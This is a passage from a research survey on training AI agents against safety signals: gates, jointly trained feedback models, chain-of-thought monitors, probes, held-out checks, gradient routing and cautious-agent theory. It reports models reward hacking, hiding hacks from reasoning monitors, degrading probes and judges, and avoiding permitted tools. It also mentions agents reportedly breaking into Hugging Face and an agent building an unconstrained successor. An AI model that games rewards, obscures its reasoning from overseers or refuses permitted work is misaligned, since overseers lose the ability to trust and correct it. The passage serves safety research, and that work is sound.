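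On tasks held back from training, with the gate off, the share of attempts containing a violation fell from 37.2% to 10.3%. Successful attacks fell from 12.4% to 0.5%, and the completion rate rose slightly, from 35.5% to 39.9%. Dropping flagged attempts from the training data without penalising them (screening) reduced violations much less. An agent trained only on successful attempts without violations still broke a rule in 28.8% of its attempts, compared with 30.8% when Yu also kept successful attempts that broke rules.

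Control experiments suggest that the agent learned from the violations and not just from seeing failures. The violation rate stayed at 31.9% when the bad examples were failed attempts without violations, but fell to 20.2% when they were randomly selected failures, about half of which had violations. The training also partly carried over to new rules. An agent trained only on banking and travel broke the office rules in 16.7% of attempts, down from 34.8%.

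Part of the improvement came from the agent avoiding certain tools altogether. Its completion rate on the travel tasks fell from 33.3% to 16.7%. It stopped creating calendar events, which some of those tasks required, even though the training attempts included 25 legitimate uses of the event-creation tool. Yu concludes that an agent needs to see a tool used in both permitted and forbidden ways to learn the difference, and that even this may not be enough.

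The gate's false positives made the problem worse. Of the 71 successful training attempts that broke a rule, 26 did so only because the gate refused something the user had asked for. Yu recommends running the gate over the untrained agent's attempts to check for such refusals before training.

Training on violations had a worse result in a separate airline test, where the agent made no changes to any booking in 60 simulated conversations and so never broke a rule about changes. It still passed 31.7% of the tests, presumably because leaving the bookings alone was the right outcome in those cases. Yu describes this as reward hacking.

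The gate was also used to measure success, so the violation rate would not include unsafe actions that the gate misses. The attack figures are a separate measure, but the gate alone already stopped the attacks that had succeeded against the untrained agent. We therefore cannot tell from either result whether the trained agent avoids unsafe actions that the gate misses.

Yu keeps the gate on after training. The gate then intervenes on 8.8% of attempts instead of 39.2%, and it still blocks every action its rules forbid.

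### Training the agent and the safety model together

In the methods so far, the safety model or rule checker mostly stays fixed while the agent learns. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Waltz*, train both. One language model answers the user. A second, the feedback model, decides whether the answer is unsafe or needlessly refuses, and if so it writes advice for a revised answer. The answering model earns 1 for an answer that has neither fault and 0 otherwise. The main part of the feedback model's reward is the improvement its advice brings:

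reward of the revised answer − reward of the original answer.

The feedback model earns 1 when its advice turns a bad answer into a good one and loses 1 when its advice spoils a good answer. It gets this reward only when it has also diagnosed the original answer correctly. Without that condition, its advice stayed useful but its diagnoses became less accurate.

Both models started as Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives averages over three sets of attack prompts and two sets of harmless requests that models tend to refuse.

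| System | Unsafe answers to attacks | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 26.5% | 25.7% |
| Untrained model with a filter | 9.0% | 29.8% |
| Answering model trained alone | 12.2% | 8.6% |
| Answering model trained alone, with a filter | 5.3% | 14.9% |
| Feedback model trained, answering model fixed | 5.1% | 14.2% |
| Both models trained | 3.7% | 7.6% |

Training the answering model alone reduced both unsafe answers and needless refusals, because its reward counts a needless refusal as a failure. Adding a filter, Llama Guard 4, prevented more unsafe answers but increased refusals each time, since a filter that can only block cannot repair an answer. Training both the answering model and the feedback model gave the lowest average for each error. The extra work at deployment is modest, as the feedback model asked for a revision on only 6.7% of ordinary requests.

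Joint training makes premise 5 false for the feedback model, which changes along with the agent. But a third language model judged which answers were unsafe or needless refusals, and training didn't update it. If that judge consistently misses some kind of harm, both the agent and the feedback model can earn full reward for answers that contain it.

### The case for keeping safety out of the reward

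Many robotics researchers prefer to leave the task reward unchanged. Walter, Markgraf and colleagues consider it notoriously difficult to write safety into a reward without creating unintended incentives (*Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, 2025).

Changing a penalty can also be slow. *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) concerns a robot hand that turns objects without dropping them. Raising the penalty for drops would have required retraining the hand for about 28 to 30 hours per object, or 42 for a wineglass, and the right penalty was hard to know in advance. Training a separate filter took about 4 hours.

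A safety term can also reduce task performance. Oh and colleagues found that, in the simulated car's goal task, an agent trained with a standard constrained method earned much less reward than one trained behind a filter for the same amount of time.

*FAITH* goes furthest in separating the task and safety objectives. It alternates between updating the filter for safety and updating the policy for reward. It also keeps earlier unsafe moments in the filter's training data, so the filter doesn't lose what it learned from them as the policy changes. Because the filter isn't fixed during training, it may close gaps that the policy begins to exploit.

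This separation works well if the filter is sound or nearly sound. If the filter has a gap that its own training doesn't close, a joint reward can give the policy an incentive to avoid it, but only for unsafe actions that the safety signal flags more often than it flags safe alternatives.

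## What happens when the safety signal is part of the reward

After an agent is trained on a reward that includes a safety signal, the signal may no longer flag unsafe actions more often than safe ones. The signal is a proxy for safety, usually a classifier or another language model, and it has blind spots. The agent can avoid a penalty by acting safely or by acting unsafely in a way the signal misses, and training reinforces both.

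A penalty gives the agent extra reward for finding the signal's mistakes, which a filter outside the reward does not. Suppose, as before, that the signal flags half of the delivery agent's trips through the unmarked lane and 5% of its trips the long way round. With a penalty of 20, an ordinary trip through the lane is worth 9.5 − 10 = −0.5 on average, and the long way round is worth 6. But if the signal flags one way of driving through the lane only 10% of the time, that trip is worth 7.5, which is more than the safe route. Without the penalty, every trip through the lane would earn 9.5, so training would not favour the one that the signal usually misses. The penalty makes that trip worth 8 points more than an ordinary one.

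A penalty above 50 would make the safe route best again, but it would also increase the reward for finding a trip that the safety signal flags even less often, which is an example of Goodhart's law.

### Penalties on written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers use a monitor, typically a second model, to check this text for signs of cheating, and they could easily penalise whatever it finds. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) is an early demonstration of the risk of doing so. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, report its finding that such penalties can fail to suppress reward hacking and can lead the model to obscure its reasoning. They add that later work found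 signs of the same problem when monitors checked only the model's output.

According to *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), Google accidentally applied a penalty of this kind when a penalty for taking shortcuts also covered the model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning during training, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

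Anyone who relied on the model's own words would have concluded that cheating had fallen by more than half, when it had probably increased. If the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, silent hacks grew from about 11 to 46 for every 100 hacks at the start of training.

This run was small and didn't contribute to any production model. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model mentioned hacking at about the same rate throughout, which is evidence that the penalty made the model stop mentioning hacking in the first run. Google cites the result as a reason for not penalising what its models write in their reasoning.

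Anthropic has accidentally trained against its models' written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), more than once, according to *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Redwood Research argues that such accidents make it harder to judge current models, because misbehaviour may look unintentional when the reasoning is misleading. Developers may also pass the problem on to later models if they use these models' reasoning to start training them. Redwood Research also notes that Anthropic doesn't currently rely much on written reasoning in its risk report.

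### Monitored training in three environments

Wong and colleagues studied penalties under more controlled conditions. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, in three environments that each had a loophole.

| Environment | What earns reward | Loophole |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 3 points for passing the tests, 0.5 for code that compiles | replace the function that runs the tests |
| Medical chat | 1 point for matching a doctor's answer, 0.5 for wrongly agreeing with the patient | agree with a patient's mistaken diagnosis |
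| Biography writing | number of facts, share of them that are true, and quality | add many facts that aren't true |

Nobody prompted the model to cheat or trained it on examples of cheating beforehand. Wong and colleagues ran each experiment ten times, changing the order of the training data for each run. The model answered without written reasoning, so the monitors could use only its answers or its internal activity.

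The researchers used two kinds of monitor. A *probe* is a small classifier that reads the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it writes. A *judge* is a larger language model, Qwen3 235B in most experiments, that reads the finished answer. Neither was designed for the particular loophole. They set each monitor's cutoff to flag about 5% of honest answers.

In the coding environment, the model learned to cheat in all ten runs without a monitor. When a monitor, either the judge or the probe, penalised cheating, the model still learned to cheat in most runs. Training with the judge only slightly increased the number of problems the model could solve honestly, and training with the probe slightly reduced it.

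### Why accuracy before training predicted little

To find out why the monitors failed, Wong and colleagues simulated monitors with 90%, 70% and 50% accuracy by randomly flipping some of the correct labels. A model can't learn to exploit random errors because they follow no pattern. The simulated monitors with 90% and 70% accuracy suppressed cheating and preserved honest performance at least as well as real monitors that were equally or more accurate before training.

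The rewards help explain the result at 90% accuracy. Suppose the penalty is 3 points, the same as the reward for passing the tests. A cheat that goes undetected earns 3.5 points and one that the monitor catches earns 0.5, so cheating is worth on average

0.1 × 3.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.8.

At the point where cheating tends to break out, the model solves about 35% of problems honestly. The monitor wrongly flags 10% of honest attempts, so trying to solve the problem is worth

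0.35 × 3 + 0.5 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25.

Honest work therefore earns more reward than cheating, as the inequality for the penalty size predicts. At 70% accuracy, the same calculation gives 1.4 for cheating and 0.65 for honest work, so it can't fully explain why the 70% monitors still matched or beat the real ones.

A real monitor's accuracy can change as the model learns. In the first three runs with the Qwen3 235B judge, its accuracy fell by 43%. If the detection rate in the calculation above dropped from 90% to 50%, cheating would be worth 2 points, more than honest work.

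Four judges had similar accuracy before training, but the more capable ones lost less of it during training. The model solved 19.4% of test problems after training with the GLM 5.1 judge and 12.7% after training with the Qwen3 235B judge. Letting the judges reason before their verdicts made Qwen3 235B more accurate at the end of training but GLM 5.1 less accurate.

Wong and colleagues also trained a probe on examples of this form of cheating from three earlier runs. When they repeated those runs with the probe, the model never learned to cheat, and the probe's scores didn't drift. The probe also suppressed cheating in seven new runs, but there the training changed the model's activations so that the probe scored the same text 0.32 lower on a scale from 0 to 1. A penalty can therefore weaken a monitor even while cheating stays rare.

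### Weak penalties, strong penalties and screening

A penalty must be large enough to deter cheating, but a large penalty can make the model learn mainly to avoid the monitor. Wong and colleagues varied the penalty from half to twice the reward for a correct answer. They also varied how readily the monitor flagged answers, and whether the penalty was all-or-nothing or proportional to the monitor's score.

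Small or infrequent penalties did not reduce cheating, and the model continued to cheat and incurred the penalties. Where the monitor's penalties made up a larger share of the reward early in training, fewer runs ended in cheating (a correlation of −0.65). The probes' scores also drifted further, but this correlation was much weaker (−0.24). With the larger penalty proportional to the score, 40% of runs degenerated until the model gave only incorrect answers.

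Screening, which only drops flagged attempts, gives the model less information about the monitor. With probes, screening completely prevented the drift in scores. The model still learned to cheat in ways the probe had missed from the start, since those attempts stayed in the training data with their full reward. With judges, screening had no benefit.

In Yu's experiments on security rules, penalties worked better than screening, but the rule checker was fixed, so changes in the model's activations couldn't affect it. Penalties seem to suit signals that are hard to fool. Screening with a probe avoids damaging the probe, but doesn't catch what the probe already misses.

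### What better design achieved

Easier problems also reduced cheating. The coding model could initially solve 20% of the standard problems, and all unmonitored training runs on them ended in cheating. When Wong and colleagues trained it on an easier set, of which it could initially solve 49%, only 60% of unmonitored runs ended in cheating, and the cheating appeared about 70 training steps later on average. Honest attempts at easy problems earn reward more often, so the loophole offers less of an advantage.

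Wong and colleagues then applied these findings to the other two environments. They lowered the monitors' cutoffs to catch more cheating, replaced some hard problems with easier ones, and used a more capable judge. For the probes, they switched from penalties to screening.

| Environment | Monitor | Effect of the original design on cheating | Effect of the improved design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical chat | probe | none | down 22.4 points |
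| Medical chat | judge | some reduction | down 23.2 points |
| Biography writing | probe | none | down 9 points |
| Biography writing | judge | none | down 86.2 points |

In medical chat, the improved probe and the improved judge both brought cheating down to the level of a model trained without the loophole. Compared with training without a monitor, the probe reduced performance by 1.2 points and the judge didn't reduce it. In biography writing, the judge fully suppressed cheating, but the probe detected only about 30% of the cheating that emerged during training, compared with 68% in its own training data.

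Despite these gains, Wong and colleagues conclude that no method fully prevented reward hacking without some loss of performance. The medical judge seems to come closest to doing so. All the results are for one small model and loopholes the researchers already knew about, and larger models may behave in more sophisticated ways.

### Keeping one check out of training

Developers can train on one safety signal and keep another only for testing. Training then gives the agent no direct reward for exploiting the second signal's mistakes. If the first signal shows less cheating and the second doesn't, the developers know something has gone wrong.

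This works less well if the two signals share weaknesses. Wong and colleagues tested three other judges on the runs in which Qwen3 235B had lost 43% of its accuracy. None of the three was used in training, but their accuracy still fell by 34%, 33% and 30%. The confidence intervals are wide, roughly 12% to 51% across the three judges. They suggest that stronger judges or better instructions might have reduced the loss. Checks that use a different kind of evidence, such as a person inspecting the results, may share fewer weaknesses with the judge used in training.

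A held-out check also loses some of its independence whenever developers act on its results. Suppose it passes a badly behaved model 10% of the time, and the developers keep retraining until a model passes. If ten successive models are all bad and the check's errors are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one passes. Repeated retraining is a much weaker search than training directly on the check, because each attempt requires a whole training run, but it still selects for the check's mistakes.

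### Updating the filter as attacks change

Developers can also retrain the filter to block an exploit once they discover it. *AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a guard, a language model that checks another model's tool calls against written rules. A rule might limit transfers to $500.

In each of ten rounds, an attacking model wrote requests designed to make an agent break the rules. The system ran the agent's tool calls in a simulated environment, kept those that a rule checker could classify, and trained the guard on equal numbers of violations and permitted calls. In one version, the attacker used the same 18 strategies throughout. In the other, it added new strategies that had worked and finished with 25.

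| Guard | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks blocked | Attacks that succeeded, new settings | Harmless tasks blocked, new settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.6% | 3.6% | 17.1% | 2.0% |
| After ten rounds, fixed strategies | 10.8% | 6.7% | 9.2% | 5.9% |
| After ten rounds, growing strategies | 8.2% | 7.5% | 7.9% | 5.9% |

Most of the improvement came from training on fresh examples, which both versions did. The growing collection of strategies cut successful attacks by a further 2.6 points in familiar settings (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 4.1). In new settings the further reduction was smaller and could be due to chance.

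Even the gain in familiar settings depended on how the operator used the guard's verdicts. The guard could block a call or recommend verifying it first, and the main results counted only blocks. In most cases where the growing collection helped, the other guard had already recommended verification. When Shang and colleagues counted these recommendations as blocks, the advantage disappeared.

The agent and the attacking model kept the same weights throughout, so this experiment doesn't test whether updates can keep up with an agent that learns from getting past the filter. The guard also depended on a rule checker to identify the violations it had missed. For harms that no checker can recognise, retraining may never include the examples that the filter needs.

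### Confining the unwanted behaviour to removable parameters

In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) use a monitor to decide where a model stores what it learns, without changing the model's reward. Their method, GRAFT, adds two small sets of parameters to a trained model, a *retain* set meant to learn the task and a *forget* set meant to learn the cheating.

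Both sets are active while the model attempts a task. If the monitor flags the attempt, training updates only the forget set; otherwise it updates both. After training, the developers delete the forget set. So that the model works well without it, the method also trains the model on some tasks with the forget set switched off.

Ward and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-8B on the arithmetic puzzles with rewritable tests. The model could cheat in three ways, and their monitor caught every instance of one and none of the other two. When they penalised flagged attempts, the model stopped using the method the monitor caught but still cheated undetected on about 26% of attempts. The size of the penalty made little difference. A developer who saw only the monitor's results might have concluded that the model was not cheating.

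With GRAFT, the model cheated on up to 38% of attempts during training. Once Ward and colleagues deleted the forget set, cheating of all kinds fell to nearly zero. On a version of the task that made cheating impossible, the model also solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than before training. When they trained both sets on every attempt and then deleted one, the model still cheated about 22% of the time, so sending flagged attempts to the forget set did help reduce cheating.

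This may have worked because a model that already earns high reward from detected cheating gains little by discovering another method. The undetected methods didn't emerge during this training. A penalty gives the model more reason to find them, because it removes the benefit of the detected method but not of the others.

That explanation doesn't cover all the results. In some of six simpler environments, the model used undetected methods throughout training, and deleting the forget set still greatly reduced their use. Perhaps the forget set had learned something common to detected and undetected cheating, but Ward and colleagues have little direct evidence for this. Penalties and screening both left high rates of undetected cheating in these environments.

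GRAFT can fail if the forget set's behaviour doesn't extend to the undetected methods, since unflagged cheating also trains the retain set. The model may also store useful skills in the forget set and lose them when developers delete it. If every attempt during training is a cheat, the model gets no practice at the real task. Ward and colleagues deliberately chose environments where penalties fail, so their results don't show how often GRAFT would do better than penalties in ordinary training.

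### Making the agent wary of new plans

An agent can game a safety signal only if it can find something the signal misses. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an agent that avoids some dangerous plans without such a signal, because it regards unfamiliar situations as potentially disastrous. Its actual rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but it believes they could fall as low as −L, where L is a large number. After long experience of good rewards, it has little to gain from trying something new and, as far as it knows, a lot to lose.

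The agent hands control to a trusted mentor, such as a human operator, whenever its expected future reward drops to −1 or below. Suppose it assigns probability p to a future in which every reward is −L. Since no other future can be worth more than 1, its expected reward is at most

(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−L) = 1 − (L + 1)p.

This reaches −1 when p = 2/(L + 1). With L = 999, the agent hands over control if it assigns a 0.2% probability to disaster.

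The agent has such suspicions because it considers every world that a computer program could simulate, and gives more weight to simpler programs. One possible world behaves normally until some event E happens for the first time, then gives a reward of −L forever. Past experience can't rule this world out if E has never happened. If a short program can recognise E, a fairly short program can also describe this world, so the agent gives it a noticeable probability.

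Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent will never be the first to cause E, before a mentor does, if

L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C),

where K(E) is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises E, and C is a constant. Each extra bit in the description doubles the value of L needed. The guarantee doesn't require anyone to list the dangerous events in advance, and the mentor needs to know only a safe action, without having to recognise every dangerous one.

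They also prove that the agent eventually performs at least about as well as its best mentor at almost all times. To learn from the mentors, it hands over control at random, with a probability of 10% at step 1,000 and 1% at step 1,000,000. The length of these handovers slowly increases over time.

For the delivery agent, the theorem would cover the first trip down any lane where people walk, if L were large enough and no mentor had ever made such a trip. But the same caution would stop the agent from being the first to try a safe short cut. More generally, the agent can't distinguish good surprises from bad ones, which may prevent it from achieving results its mentors couldn't.

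No computer can run the agent exactly, and Ebtekar and Cohen report no experiments with an approximation. A trained neural network might not be as cautious where the theory requires it. Ebtekar and Cohen also warn that the agent might build a successor without the handcuffs, and that a mentor who took control of the original might be unable to stop the successor.

### Treating training as an institution

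A more speculative proposal is to design training more like a legal system. Developers would focus less on perfecting a single signal and more on how several fallible checks, each with different information, correct one another. If the agent optimises whatever reward it receives, adding another classifier only gives it a different imperfect reward. The agent can also keep generating attempts, while people can label only a limited number of difficult cases.

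The agent would first have a right to appeal. If a missing file makes a task impossible, the agent could point this out and ask for a ruling. Without that option, cheating may be the only way to earn reward. OpenAI's agents were in a similar position before they broke into Hugging Face, because no OpenAI model had ever solved most of the tasks they discussed. Models also cheat less on easier problems, which suggests that giving agents an achievable honest option helps.

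To discourage frivolous appeals, the agent would state the probability p that its appeal will succeed, then lose (p − x)² from its reward, where x is 1 if the appeal succeeds and 0 if it fails. An agent whose appeal has a 20% chance of success expects to lose 0.16 if it reports 20%, but 0.65 if it reports 90%. It therefore does best by reporting its honest estimate.

After each task, the agent would also report any cheating in a separate confession. A verifier would examine the attempt independently and compare it with a growing archive of earlier exploits. A more powerful verifier would settle disagreements and pass the hardest cases to people. The reward for confessing would have to stay separate from the reward for the task, or the agent might cheat to have something to confess.

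The agent and the first verifier might still develop the same blind spot, so the proposal includes expensive audits of randomly chosen attempts, including unflagged ones. Because these audits are rare, they can deter cheating only if the penalty is large. Training can still reward any kind of cheating that the auditors consistently miss.
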